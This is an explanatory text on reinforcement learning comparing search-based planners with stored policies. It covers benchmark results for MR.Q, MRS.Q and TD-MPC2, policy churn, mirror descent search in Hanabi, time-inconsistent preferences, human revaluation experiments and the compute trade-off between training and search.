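The table compares the agents' scores after a million training steps, averaged over ten runs per task. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, with or without movable hands. Scores outside Gym are fractions of 1,000 points.

| Agent | Gym | Control suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
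|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

In Gym, search hurt performance substantially before the changes and improved it slightly after them, though the confidence intervals for 1.46 and 1.54 overlap. The gain was clearest for the humanoid with hands, where the unmodified planner had already helped. On the control suite, MRS.Q performed much better than MR.Q with the unmodified planner but slightly worse than MR.Q without search.

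MRS.Q also differs from MR.Q by adding no random noise to its actions, representing states differently and putting more weight on predicting when an episode will end. Chang and colleagues therefore changed one part at a time. Going from ten value functions back to two lowered the Gym score by 0.63 and the score for the humanoid with hands by 0.40, and using five did not recover the full gain. Using the average of the ten instead of their minimum as the terminal value, while still training with the minimum, lowered the Gym score by 0.33. So the planner needs cautious estimates when it chooses actions as well as when the agent learns.

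These tests show that the minimum matters for an agent that searches, but not how much of the gain over MR.Q comes from search. Measuring that would require comparing MRS.Q with an agent that has ten value functions and all the smaller changes but acts without a planner.

The remedy also helped TD-MPC2, but less. With the minimum of ten, its average score rose by 0.11 for the humanoid with hands and by 0.02 to 0.07 on the other three sets of tasks. The change in Gym was well within the uncertainty. On the dog standing task, one of those where TD-MPC2's planner had hurt performance, the score rose from 443 to 813.

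BMPC, BOOM and TD-M(PC)² deal with the mismatch by moving the stored policy towards the planner. Chang and colleagues object that the planner is an unstable target, because its choices change much faster during training than the stored policy's. In their tests, MRS.Q beat all three on Gym and on both humanoid sets, but BMPC had the best score on the control suite, at 0.86. On the humanoid without hands, none of the three beat TD-MPC2, although each had beaten it in its own paper's humanoid tests. The ranking of these methods seems to depend a good deal on the tasks and the length of training.

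### The cost of caution

Low estimates can also keep an agent from discovering rewards, which is why the guarantee for real-time dynamic programming requires optimistic initial estimates. In Chang and colleagues' detailed results, MRS.Q did worse on three control-suite tasks the more value functions it used, which is consistent with this effect.

| Value functions | Acrobot | Hopper hop | Pendulum |
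|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 604 | 379 | 829 |
| 5 | 516 | 362 | 605 |
| 10 | 468 | 267 | 577 |
| 20 | 304 | 149 | 424 |

Without search, MR.Q scored 567, 251 and 748 on these tasks. Putting random noise back into MRS.Q's actions did not raise the scores. The results vary a lot between runs, and most rows average only five runs, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Over the whole control suite, the number of value functions made little difference. Chang and colleagues think this is because most tasks in the suite give frequent rewards and do not end early when the robot falls, so overestimation does less damage.

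Search also takes much more computing time. On HalfCheetah, a million steps took 10 hours with MR.Q, 16 hours with MR.Q using ten value functions, and 53 hours with MRS.Q, mostly because of the planner. That is a lot of extra computation for the small gain in Gym, but on the humanoid with hands it came with nearly double the score.

Value errors do not always inflate a search's estimates. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) studies programs that pick teams of characters for online battle games, using simulated worlds in which the true value of every team is known. Using true values instead of learned ones improved the search's results by 1.6 points on average, and by up to 6 points in some worlds, so the errors did lead to worse choices. But the search's own estimates averaged 0.6 points below the true values of the teams it picked, with an uncertainty range that included zero. In that setting,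 a rule that kept the search close to well-supported choices lowered results by 2.7 points, more than the value errors did.

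## Conditions for search and a stored policy to choose the same actions

A searching agent and an agent with a stored policy can choose the same actions either by taking the same improvement step from the same base policy, as update equivalence requires, or by reaching a policy that neither can improve.

In the three-state example, a one-step search and a round of policy iteration from the always-stop policy choose the same action in every state, although both agents earn only 4 from A when they could earn 10. Agents that have finished improving can also agree, even if they took different steps. For example, a search of depth 3 and three rounds of policy iteration both lead to "go" in every state. The two planners that Alver and Precup compared came to perform equally well in this way.

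A one-step search can match each round of policy iteration without matching the final policy. In state A, a one-step search from the always-stop policy chooses a different action than the policy produced by all three rounds does, even though each round chose the same actions as a one-step search from the policy it started with.

### The argument for taking the same step

The claim that search and training take the same step, and that the step is an improvement, needs seven premises:

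1. The searching agent and the learner start from the same base policy and apply the same update rule.
2. They use the same model.
3. Their action values are accurate.
4. The agent searches at every decision.
5. The learner updates every state that the agent might meet, and the stored policy can hold a different action in each one.
6. Decisions can be improved separately. If several changes would each help while everything else stays fixed, they also help when made together.
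7. The agent's preferences between outcomes stay the same over time.

If all seven conditions hold, the searching agent chooses the same action at every decision as the learner would after its update, and both perform at least as well as the base policy.

The search and the learner apply the same rule to the same numbers, so they get the same answer in the current state. Searching at every decision extends the match to whole episodes, and a flexible stored policy can change its answer for one state without changing its answers for others. Separate improvement and stable preferences make the step an improvement. They also affect whether the two agents match, because without them the result depends on the order in which a learner updates its decisions and on when it makes its plan.

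### Different inputs and close decisions

Changing the base policy can change the choice. In B, a one-step search chooses to stop if its base policy always stops, but chooses to go if its base policy goes in C. A false reward in one agent's model can also change the choice, and so can searching only some of the time. An agent that searches to depth 3 in A but returns to its always-stop policy in B never reaches the reward of 10.

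The share of states in which two agents choose the same action is a poor guide to whether they perform alike. Errors in action values matter less when the best actions are nearly equal, and if two actions tie exactly, a search and a learner can keep choosing differently and earn the same. If an agent always takes an action whose value under an optimal policy is within Δ of the best, its discounted losses add up to at most Δ / (1−γ), which is 0.1 for γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.01. Two such agents could therefore choose differently in every state and still earn almost the same. Conversely, the policies "stop, go, go" and "go, go, go" differ in only one of three states, but the difference is worth 6 points to an agent that starts in A.

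### States the agent never visits

An agent that stores its search results usually updates only the states it visits. In the three-state example, an agent that always starts in A and uses one-step search therefore never reaches C or finds the 10. Its search and its stored policy choose the same action in A, but policy iteration would have found a better policy.

More time doesn't necessarily help, even for an agent that never stops moving. Bertsekas gives an example for his on-line policy iteration, which improves the action in the current state at each step and stores the result. The example uses costs instead of rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9. From state 1, the agent can move to 2 at a cost of 1 or to 3 for free. From 2, it can move to 1 or 3 for free. In 3, it can move to 2 for free or stay at a cost of 10. The best policy never pays anything, but suppose the agent starts in state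 1 with this one:

| State | Stored action | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | move to 2 | 5.3 |
| 2 | move to 1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | stay | 100 |

In states 1 and 2, the search calculates the cost of moving to 3 as 0.9 × 100 = 90, on the assumption that the agent would stay in 3 forever. The agent therefore goes back and forth between 1 and 2 and never reaches 3, where it could correct its action. A single search there would find the free move to 2 and lower the cost of state 3 to 4.3. Moving to 3 would then be the better choice in state 1.

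Bertsekas proves that his method, like ordinary policy iteration, settles on a policy after finitely many steps. By then, the agent stays within a fixed set of states, and its policy there is the best possible given what it would do outside that set. Poor actions outside the set may therefore lead to poor actions inside it.

He proposes improving one extra, randomly chosen state at each step, which makes the final policy optimal in every state. For problems that end, he suggests starting each episode in a random state. In the three-state example, the agent would have to start in C, later in B, and later still in A. If all three starts are equally likely, this takes nine episodes on average.

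### States that look alike to the network

Even if the agent visits every state, its stored policy may not match search if it can't choose an action separately for each state. Suppose that going left gives a reward of 1 in state X and 0 in state Y, and going right does the reverse. A search that can tell the states apart gets a reward of 1 every time. But the policy network receives the same input in both states, so it must go left with the same probability p in both. Its average reward is p in X and 1−p in Y.

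If X and Y are equally common, the network earns 0.5 whatever p is. If X comes up 80% of the time, the best the network can do is always go left, which earns 0.8. Training it to imitate the search gives a worse result. The best fit to the search's choices is their average, p = 0.8, which earns

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Distillation can miss even the best policy the network can represent. The search has an advantage here only if its model distinguishes X from Y. A model that works from the same input as the network would also fail to distinguish them.

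Unlike a table, a network can change its output for one state when it trains on another, even if it can tell the two states apart. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls this side effect churn, and defines it by comparison with a hypothetical network whose outputs change only for the states in the current training batch. Churn occurs in both value and policy networks, and the two kinds of churn affect each other during training.

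*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a training update changes the policies of two agents that learn action values for Atari games and normally take the action with the highest value. A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for the other. The median estimate among more than 50 practitioners was that it would take 1,000 updates to change the action in 10% of states. In small problems with values stored in a table, value iteration and policy iteration changed the action in each state only about once during training.

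The main cause of churn seems to be the deep network itself. Churn continued when Schaul and colleagues fixed either the training data or the training targets, but it fell sharply when they limited learning to a linear function. Near-ties between action values also contribute. A training method that widens the gaps between these values reduced churn substantially, and late in training the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states at each update, although scores had stopped changing. Exact ties explain little of the churn, because most switches were not between actions known to have identical effects.

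Churn also helps an agent visit more states, because its preferences keep shifting. In many games, the agents learned well without any deliberate random moves after an initial phase. When Schaul and colleagues also made one agent act from an older, rarely updated copy of its network, its performance often collapsed. Neither agent searches, so the figures give only a rough idea of how far a network trained on search results would drift from those results.

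### Partners who improve at the same time

An agent that sees the current state can improve its decisions separately. The policy improvement theorem allows it to change its action in every state at once, using values from the old policy. This can fail when several agents act together. Suppose two partners each choose L or R without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same payoff:

| | Second partner plays L | Second partner plays R |
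|---|---|---|
| First partner plays L | 1 | 2 |
| First partner plays R | 2 | 0 |

Under the base policy, both partners play L. Each partner searches on the assumption that the other will follow the base policy, finds that R would raise the payoff from 1 to 2, and switches. Both then play R and get nothing. If they search again with this as their base policy, each finds that L would raise the payoff from 0 to 2, and they both switch back.

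Bertsekas uses the same game, written in terms of costs, to show that rollout can lose its guarantee when partners don't coordinate. A learner that updates both partners' stored policies at the same time makes the same mistake, so search and the stored policies still choose the same actions, but the resulting policy is worse. A learner that updates the partners in turn does better. The first partner switches to R, the second takes this into account and stays with L, and the payoff is 2. Partners that search can do the same only if they have agreed on an order and each knows what the earlier ones chose.

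Taking turns can still leave the partners stuck, as it can with Bertsekas's spiders. If the payoff were 1 for both playing L, 2 for both playing R and 0 otherwise, partners whose base policy is L would stay with it, because neither could gain by switching alone. Bertsekas suspects that such base policies are rare in practice. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) notes that any search that assumes the partner follows the base policy will miss improvements that require both to switch. Checking every combination is impossible in a large game, and the paper estimates that the card game Hanabi has about 20²⁰ combinations at each step.

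### Why small steps avoid the problem

Sokota and colleagues let partners search at the same time but keep each new policy close to the base policy. Their method, mirror descent search, estimates the action values by simulation and then sets

π′(a) ∝ π(a) exp( η q̂(a) )

where η is the step size. This is MPO's formula with η = 1/λ, so a small step size means a strong penalty for moving away from the base policy.

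The game with L and R shows why this helps. Suppose both partners play R with probability p, and they raise this probability by δ₁ and δ₂. The expected payoff then changes by

(1 − 3p)(δ₁ + δ₂) − 3δ₁δ₂

The first term adds up the gains that the partners' separate searches predict. The second is the harm from both partners changing at once, which neither search includes. If both jump from p = 0 to p = 1, the predicted gain is 2 and the harm is 3, so the payoff falls by 1. If both move from 0 to 0.1, the gain is 0.2 and the harm is only 0.03. Halving the step halves the gain but divides the harm by four, so a small enough step always raises the payoff.

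Starting from p = 0.1, one mirror descent update by both partners gives these results:

| Step size η | Probability of R afterwards | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0.10 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Sokota and colleagues prove that this works in any game where all players share the same payoff. If every player applies mirror descent at every decision point at once, with a small enough step, the expected payoff rises unless the update leaves the policy unchanged. The base policy must give every action some probability, because the formula multiplies the old probabilities, so an action with zero probability would stay at zero.

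The theorem doesn't specify how small the step must be, and it doesn't guarantee the best joint policy. In the variant where the reward is 2 if both partners play R and 1 if both play L, partners who start at p = 0.1 move towards L.

### Mirror descent search in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. They also learn about their own cards from their partners' moves, which requires knowing how the partners choose them. If a partner starts choosing moves by search, the same move may mean something different, and the other player can draw the wrong conclusion.

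*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SPARTA, which deals with this in two ways. In the simpler version, only one player searches while the others keep to the base policy. Lerer and colleagues prove that this search can't lower the expected score, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the number of simulations grows. When several players searched independently, each assuming that the others followed the base policy, they played poorly.

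In the other version, several players can search, but to interpret the others' moves, each must repeat their searches exactly, down to the random numbers. A player doesn't know what a partner sees, so it has to repeat the search for every hand the partner might be looking at. With two players, there may be nearly 10 million possibilities. The players agree on a limit and use the base policy when the number exceeds it. A hint can reduce the number afterwards, which lets them catch up on an earlier search. With a limit of 10,000, they could search on 86% of turns.

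Mirror descent search avoids this repetition. Sokota and colleagues trained a base policy by self-play, together with a model that predicts the hidden cards as if everyone had followed the base policy. Both players then searched on every turn, using 10,000 samples from the model. The table compares the results with those of SPARTA and RL search, a method from *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* that adjusts a value network during search. In the seven-card game, players hold more cards and have fewer hints, so there are too many possible hands to list.

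| Method | Players searching | Five cards: seconds per move | Five cards: score | Seven cards: seconds per move | Seven cards: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | none | – | 24.24 | – | 23.66 |
| SPARTA, learned card model | one | 1 | 24.52 | 1 | 24.17 |
| RL search | one | 35 | 24.59 | 35 | 24.14 |
| SPARTA, exact card probabilities | both | 450 | 24.61 | – | – |
| RL search | both | 180 | 24.62 | 310 | 24.18 |
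| Mirror descent search | both | 2 | 24.62 | 2 | 24.28 |

RL search and the exact version of SPARTA used a different base policy with almost the same score. The standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.04 points, so mirror descent search was about as good as the slower methods in the five-card game and better in the seven-card game. Small differences in score matter at this level. In Lerer and colleagues' experiments, a rise from 24.53 to 24.61 increased the share of perfect games from 71.1% to 75.5%.

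Step size had much the same effect in seven-card Hanabi as in the game with L and R. The gain rose with η and then fell, and steps that were too large could leave the players worse off than without search. Sokota and colleagues explain that small steps miss opportunities, while large ones take the players so far from the base policy that their guesses about hidden cards are no longer reliable. They used η = 20 for the results in the table. This value can't be compared with those for the smaller game because it depends on the scale of the action values.

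The theorem doesn't fully cover these experiments because, after the update, the program plays the most probable action instead of sampling from the new policy. With η = 20, an action that the base policy chooses 1% of the time replaces one that it chooses 99% of the time if its estimated value is at least 0.23 points higher. The program can therefore switch actions abruptly even when the formula penalises large changes. The good scores are experimental evidence that this is safe in Hanabi, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from the penalty. The comparison with SPARTA on the same base policy changes both the search method and the number of players searching, since only one of SPARTA's players searched.

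*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) added a penalty to SPARTA, a Hanabi search method, to keep the search close to its base policy. The base policy was trained to imitate human players. With the penalty, the search scored much better than the base policy and predicted human moves at least as well.

The results for Ataraxos, the program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, are a more direct test of whether partners' improvements combine. In the two-player game, it scored 24.45 without search, 24.61 when one player searched and 24.65 when both did. With five players, the score rose from 23.49 to 24.01 when one searched and to 24.41 when all did, and the share of perfect games rose from 27% to 58%. Each additional searching player improved the score by less than the one before, and the fifth added only 0.02 points.

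Small steps are not enough when the players are opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, each player's improvement gives the other something new to exploit, so repeated updates can cycle. Sokota and colleagues damp these cycles by adding a second penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. They tested the search on small versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves, starting from a base policy of random play. They then trained an opponent to exploit each policy and scored the result from 0 to 100, where lower is better. The search reduced the score from 74 to 50 in Hex and from 78 to 50 in tic-tac-toe.

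### Preferences that change with time

A stored plan and a fresh search can also differ because the agent weighs the same rewards differently at different times. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward t days away by 1+t, and it can take 10 on day 6 or wait for 18 on day 8. On day 0, it values these rewards at about 1.4 and 2, so it plans to wait. On day 6, it values them at 10 and 6, so a fresh search chooses the immediate reward.

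| Day of planning | Value of 10 on day 6 | Value of 18 on day 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/7 = 1.43 | 18/9 = 2.00 |
| 4 | 10/3 = 3.33 | 18/5 = 3.60 |
| 5 | 10/2 = 5.00 | 18/4 = 4.50 |

A policy stored on day 0 waits for the reward of 18. An agent that replans every day also plans to wait for it through day 4, but on day 5 it takes the reward of 10 instead, even though its model and calculations are correct throughout.

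With ordinary discounting, the order of the two rewards never changes, because each day that passes raises the present value of both by the same factor, 1/γ. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that an agent's plans stay consistent in every environment only if the weights it later gives to future rewards are proportional to the weights it gave them at the start. If the weights depend only on the delay, only ordinary discounting meets this condition. An agent that counts all rewards up to a fixed date is also consistent, unlike one that always counts only the next two days.

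A search with a fixed depth and no terminal value is inconsistent in this way. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows the longer it waits: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead always plans to wait one more step before collecting, so it waits forever and earns nothing. A stored policy that carried out the agent's first plan would earn 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter note that game programs often search to a fixed depth but rarely seem to behave this badly, probably because few games have such rewards. They also prove that the loss is small if the weights change little from one step to the next, which makes the problem less serious for deep searches.

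Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, distinguish three kinds of agent with changing preferences. A pre-committed agent carries out its first plan, like an agent following a policy stored on day 0. A naive agent makes a new plan each time without expecting to change its mind, like the searching agent that takes the 10. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. On day 0, it would know that it was going to take the 10 and would immediately give up as much as 2.00 − 1.43 = 0.57 to prevent that.

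Hu and Zhou also describe how a naive agent could become sophisticated in problems where it has to decide when to stop. The agent goes through the problem repeatedly and observes how it actually behaves. In each new round, it chooses the best immediate action in every state, assuming it will afterwards behave as it did in the previous round. With T periods, this takes at most T−1 rounds, because the decisions settle in order from last to first.

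Each round is a rollout whose base policy is the agent's behaviour in the previous round. A searching agent and a learner that both go through these rounds will therefore agree again, even though their preferences change. They agree on a plan that the agent will never want to abandon, though it may not be the plan the agent would have liked best at the start. There may be several such plans. The agent that looks two steps ahead has two, one in which it collects 1/2 immediately and one in which it waits one step for 2/3.

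## Behaviour after rewards or surroundings change

Two agents that chose the same actions throughout training can act differently once rewards or surroundings change. Suppose one agent in the three-state example has a stored policy of going in every state, while another searches to depth 3 at each decision and also always goes. Both get 10. Then the reward for stopping in A changes to 12. If someone enters the new reward in the planner's model, the planner compares 12 with 10 and stops in A immediately. The stored policy still goes, because it holds only the action that was best under the old reward. If the model isn't updated, the planner also keeps going, and neither agent discovers the new reward because neither ever stops in A.

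The difference is clearer when the change is further away. Suppose the reward for "stop" in A is 4 again, and the reward for "go" in C falls from 10 to 2. Both agents observe the change in an episode that starts in C. When the planner next starts in A, it stops and receives 4. An agent that stores action values and updates them only from real steps has so far corrected only the value of "go" in C. From A it still goes all the way to C and receives 2, which lowers the value of "go" in B. In the next episode it goes to B, stops there and receives 3. It doesn't stop in A until the third episode from A, even if each update completely replaces the old value.

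A planner that stops searching before the end of the episode also relies on stored values. A one-step search from A that uses the old terminal value of 10 for B would still choose "go". If the planner instead used a rollout that followed the stored policy to the end, the rollout would include the reward of 2 and the planner would choose "stop".

Changes in transitions can also mislead a planner. Suppose "go" in C gives a reward of 10 again, but "go" in B now ends the episode with no reward. A planner with an outdated model chooses "go" in A and again in B and gets nothing, as does the stored policy. Once the planner has recorded that transition, it stops in A and earns 4. The agent with stored action values needs one more episode, in which it earns 3, before it does the same.

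### Tests for habits and planning

Psychologists use the same logic to test whether an animal or a person is planning. In outcome devaluation, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and returns the lever but delivers no food. A rat that keeps pressing seems to be acting from habit, since it has had no chance to learn from new outcomes of pressing.

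Revaluation tests check whether people update their preferences when part of a learned sequence changes. In the version that *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes, people first see two sequences of three images, each leading to a different reward. They then see the sequences again from the second image onwards, with one change. In reward revaluation, the two rewards swap places. In transition revaluation, the third images swap places, and each keeps its reward. Finally, people say which of the two first images they prefer. Either change should reverse their preference, but they have never seen a first image followed by its new outcome, so they have to combine what they learned in the two phases.

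Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) point out in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* that an agent can adapt to outcome devaluation and reward revaluation with a method that takes less computation than planning. Researchers traditionally took success in both tests as a sign of planning.

### Stored predictions of future states

Peter Dayan showed that an agent can store something between a list of action values and a full model. The successor representation is a table of how often the agent expects to visit each state. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the resulting value of a state as

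v_π(s) = Σ_s′ M_π(s,s′) r_π(s′)

where M_π(s,s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s and follows π, and r_π(s′) is the average reward it earns there. The agent can keep the same counts for each possible first action. When a reward changes, it only has to replace one number and add up again.

An agent that has learned to go in every state expects one visit to each of A, B and C. If the reward for "go" in C changes to 2, the value of going from A becomes 0 + 0 + 2 = 2, so the agent stops and receives 4 instead. A rollout would compute the same value by simulation. Stored predictions therefore also give one step of policy improvement under the new rewards, as long as the transitions and the old policy's predictions remain correct.

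They fail if the transitions change, because the counts for A still include a visit to C that no longer happens. They can also fail when a reward appears somewhere the old policy never goes, which psychologists call policy revaluation. Suppose the agent has learned to stop in A for a reward of 12, and would choose "go" in B and C. The reward for stopping in B then rises to 20. The agent should go to B and stop there, but its predictions are based on going on from B to C and ending up with 10, so it still stops in A. The table compares the agents' choices in A after they learn of each change by starting in a later state.

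| Change | Best choice in A | Stored action values | Stored predictions | Planner with a current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go" in C falls to 2 | stop | go | stop | stop |
| "Go" in B ends the episode | stop | go | go | stop |
| "Stop" in B rises to 20, with 12 for stopping in A | go | stop | stop | go |

Musial and colleagues tested 520 people online, half of them with high-risk drinking habits, in a virtual bar or apartment. Each environment had ten states and four routes from the start. People made 24 trips from the start to learn the best route, then nine that began partway through, where something had changed. They then made five more choices from the start without seeing the outcomes.

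The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment changed routes about as rarely after a transition change as in a control condition where the best route stayed the same. The odds of changing routes were about 1,190 times as high after reward revaluation, and about 770 times as high after policy revaluation, as after a transition change. The statistical model used to estimate these ratios allows for differences between people, which tends to make the ratios larger than the raw percentages would suggest.

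Stored predictions can account for the failure with transitions but not for the success with policy revaluation. In earlier experiments, people were about as poor at policy revaluation as at transition revaluation. Musial and colleagues suggest that people may store predictions for random choices instead of for their learned policy. In the last row of the table, such an agent expects to stop in B half the time and to reach the 10 in C a quarter of the time. Going from A is then worth 10 + 2.5 = 12.5, just enough to beat 12. However, predictions based on random choices undervalue long routes. In the original example, going from A would be worth only 4, the same as stopping.

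A planner that learns transitions more slowly than rewards would produce a similar pattern. Musial and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because their model of random-choice predictions fitted the data slightly better. People also responded faster after transition changes than after reward changes (529 milliseconds on average, compared with 576), although a planner would need as much computation after either. But Musial and colleagues chose these explanations after seeing the results, and the data do not rule out the planner. In the bar, high-risk and low-risk drinkers both seemed to rely more on stored action values, and the two groups did not differ in their use of stored predictions.

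### Replay before the next choice

An agent with a stored policy can also adapt by updating it between decisions. Dyna does this by replaying remembered transitions. After the reward in C falls to 2, replaying "go" in B lowers its value to 2, and then replaying "go" in A lowers its value to 3. The agent now stops in A at its next opportunity, without searching. The order of updates matters, as in asynchronous value iteration, so prioritised sweeping starts from surprising events and works backwards through the states that lead to them.

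In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) looked for this kind of replay in 24 people. The participants played thieves searching buildings for money. From a starting room they could enter either of two other rooms, each with two places to look. After learning the best route, they practised only in the two later rooms. In half the games, the rewards there changed so that the other room became the better choice. This phase included three 30-second rests. Afterwards, participants chose four times from the starting room without feedback.

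The starting room had a picture of a face and the later rooms had pictures of scenes, or the other way round. Momennejad and colleagues could therefore use brain scans to look for activity related to the starting room during the rests, when participants had not seen it for some time. In games where the best route had changed, people with more of this activity were more likely to switch to the new route, with a rank correlation of 0.54. In the other games the correlation was −0.13, and the difference was statistically significant. Activity related to the starting room also declined from the first rest to the third, as the new rewards became less surprising.

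This supports the idea that people update their choices during rest, but the study had only 24 participants and did not manipulate replay. The scans could only distinguish faces from scenes, so they do not show that people mentally worked through the route.

Replay can lead to the same choice as search only if it has enough time between the change and the next decision, and a long route may need many updates. If the remembered transitions are out of date, replay will store the wrong action.

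### Planners in unfamiliar surroundings

Recent work on artificial agents shows how much a planner depends on an up-to-date model. In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models for four simulated control tasks, such as pushing a block or moving a robot arm, and then changed the effects of actions. In one case, commands moved the agent at right angles to the intended direction. The task and the planner's reward estimate stayed the same.

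With the old model, the planner's average score over eight such changes was 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. In some examples, the model predicted a higher score for the plan that did worse. Zhang and colleagues then let the agent keep training its model on the transitions it observed, without showing it any rewards. Within 500 episodes, its average score reached 0.678. In a separate test, most of the gain disappeared when they reset the model after every episode.

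The planner averaged 0.679 before the changes, and its recovery varied by task. On a task where an arm had to reach a set position, the planner scored almost 1 before the changes and recovered only to 0.76 after one change and 0.69 after another. On the block-pushing task, it started at 0.27 and ended higher, at 0.49 and 0.62.

A trained policy that continued to learn from real rewards reached only 0.307. But in three of the four tasks it had 25,000 steps to adapt, after 2 million steps of original training, so the comparison is little evidence of how well it would perform with more experience. The planner could use every transition to correct its model, whether or not the action had worked.

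A planner can also pursue a new goal without retraining. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, trained a model on recorded movements and used it to plan routes to a goal. They then reversed the sign of the planning objective so that the same agent avoided a pursuer. It avoided the pursuer better than the one trained policy that could also be reversed. In another test, the planner reached goals in new mazes after training on as few as five layouts, while all five types of trained policy did poorly.

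With plentiful, good data from a familiar environment, the trained policies did better, reaching the goal in 86 to 100% of trials compared with 80% for the planner. The planner was also about 100 times slower to evaluate. These were simple navigation tasks, and planning does not always help this much in new mazes. Search gave Hamrick and colleagues' agents only small gains in new mazes, although Alver and Precup's searching agent coped well with mirrored ones.

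### Goals that the agent cannot reach

Some planners use a network to propose states worth reaching, then plan a route through them. This can shorten a long search, but the network may propose a state that the agent can never reach. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes targets that do not exist in the environment from real states that the agent cannot reach from its current one. In the three-state example, A is real, but an agent in B cannot return to it.

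In one grid game, the agent has to collect a sword and a shield before fighting a monster. The game ends if the agent approaches the monster without both items or steps into lava. The agent cannot put down an item it has picked up, so a proposed target state in which it lacks the sword may be reachable at first and unreachable later. For one agent, about 3% of proposed targets were impossible states and about 5% were possible but unreachable. Even a small share can matter, because a planner may choose those targets if it overestimates their value.

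Zhao and colleagues added a separate network that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. After each step, the network moves its estimate towards one plus its estimate from the next state. The estimate is zero once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends elsewhere. If the agent can never reach a target, the estimate keeps rising until the planner rejects that target.

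A check that rejects unreachable targets needs training data that include such targets. A common shortcut is to take targets only from states that the agent reached in the same episode, which provides few examples of failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used states from other episodes and targets from the proposal network. In tests on two kinds of planner, the agents chose unreachable targets less often and did better on unfamiliar layouts, averaged over 20 training runs. Rejecting impossible simulated transitions also improved a Dyna agent, which would otherwise have used them to update its stored values. The check can also wrongly reject a reachable target, which may push the agent towards a riskier one.

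Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this failure common and a safety risk, because most such planners accept the targets they generate without checking them.

### Correct and mistaken reward estimates

Changing behaviour at once helps only if the new information is right. Suppose the planner receives a report that "stop" in A now gives a reward of 12, up from 4. The planner stops, while the stored policy goes and receives 10. The planner therefore receives 2 more than the stored policy if the report is true, but 6 less if the reward is still 4. If the report has probability p of being true, stopping has an expected reward of 12p + 4(1−p), which exceeds 10 only if p is above 0.75. A planner could calculate this, but one that just replaces its old estimate acts as if p were 1.

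In this case the error shows up as soon as the planner stops. A false report of a low reward can go uncorrected for much longer. If the planner receives a report that "go" in C gives a reward of 2 when it still gives 10, it stops in A for a reward of 4 and, unless it explores, never visits C to observe the true reward.

Planning can let an agent take on a new task without retraining, as in Sobal and colleagues' experiment, where changing one sign was enough. This flexibility is also a risk, because an accidental sign change would make an agent flee from a goal it was supposed to reach. A stored policy would not react to that error until it trained on the wrong objective. But if it had originally trained on the wrong objective, correcting the reward estimate would not change its behaviour until it trained again, by replay or new experience.

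## Computing in advance or at the decision: games and language models

A stored policy takes a lot of computation to produce but little to use, while an agent that searches must do a new search at every decision. If training takes T units of computation, each search takes c, and both lead to equally good actions, training takes less computation overall for an agent that will make more than T/c decisions. But an agent that searches does so only at the states it encounters, and in a game like backgammon it will never encounter almost all of the possible states.

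*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main training of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems, took about 80,000 TPU days, where a TPU is a processor for machine learning. Its longer searches took 12 TPU hours per problem, so the training used as much compute as about 160,000 of them. But these searches rely on the trained network, so a designer has to divide a compute budget between training and search.

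### The exchange rate in board games

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. Jones used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to 8 layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against each other, with 1,024 games per pair. A program that plays perfectly on these boards set the top of the rating scale.

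All the agents used 64-node searches during training. On the largest board, Jones then tested snapshots of the agents with searches of 1 to 512 nodes and found the least search needed to reach each rating at each level of training. An agent with ten times as much training needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until its search was down to a single node.

He had expected search at the decision to take much less compute than training, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

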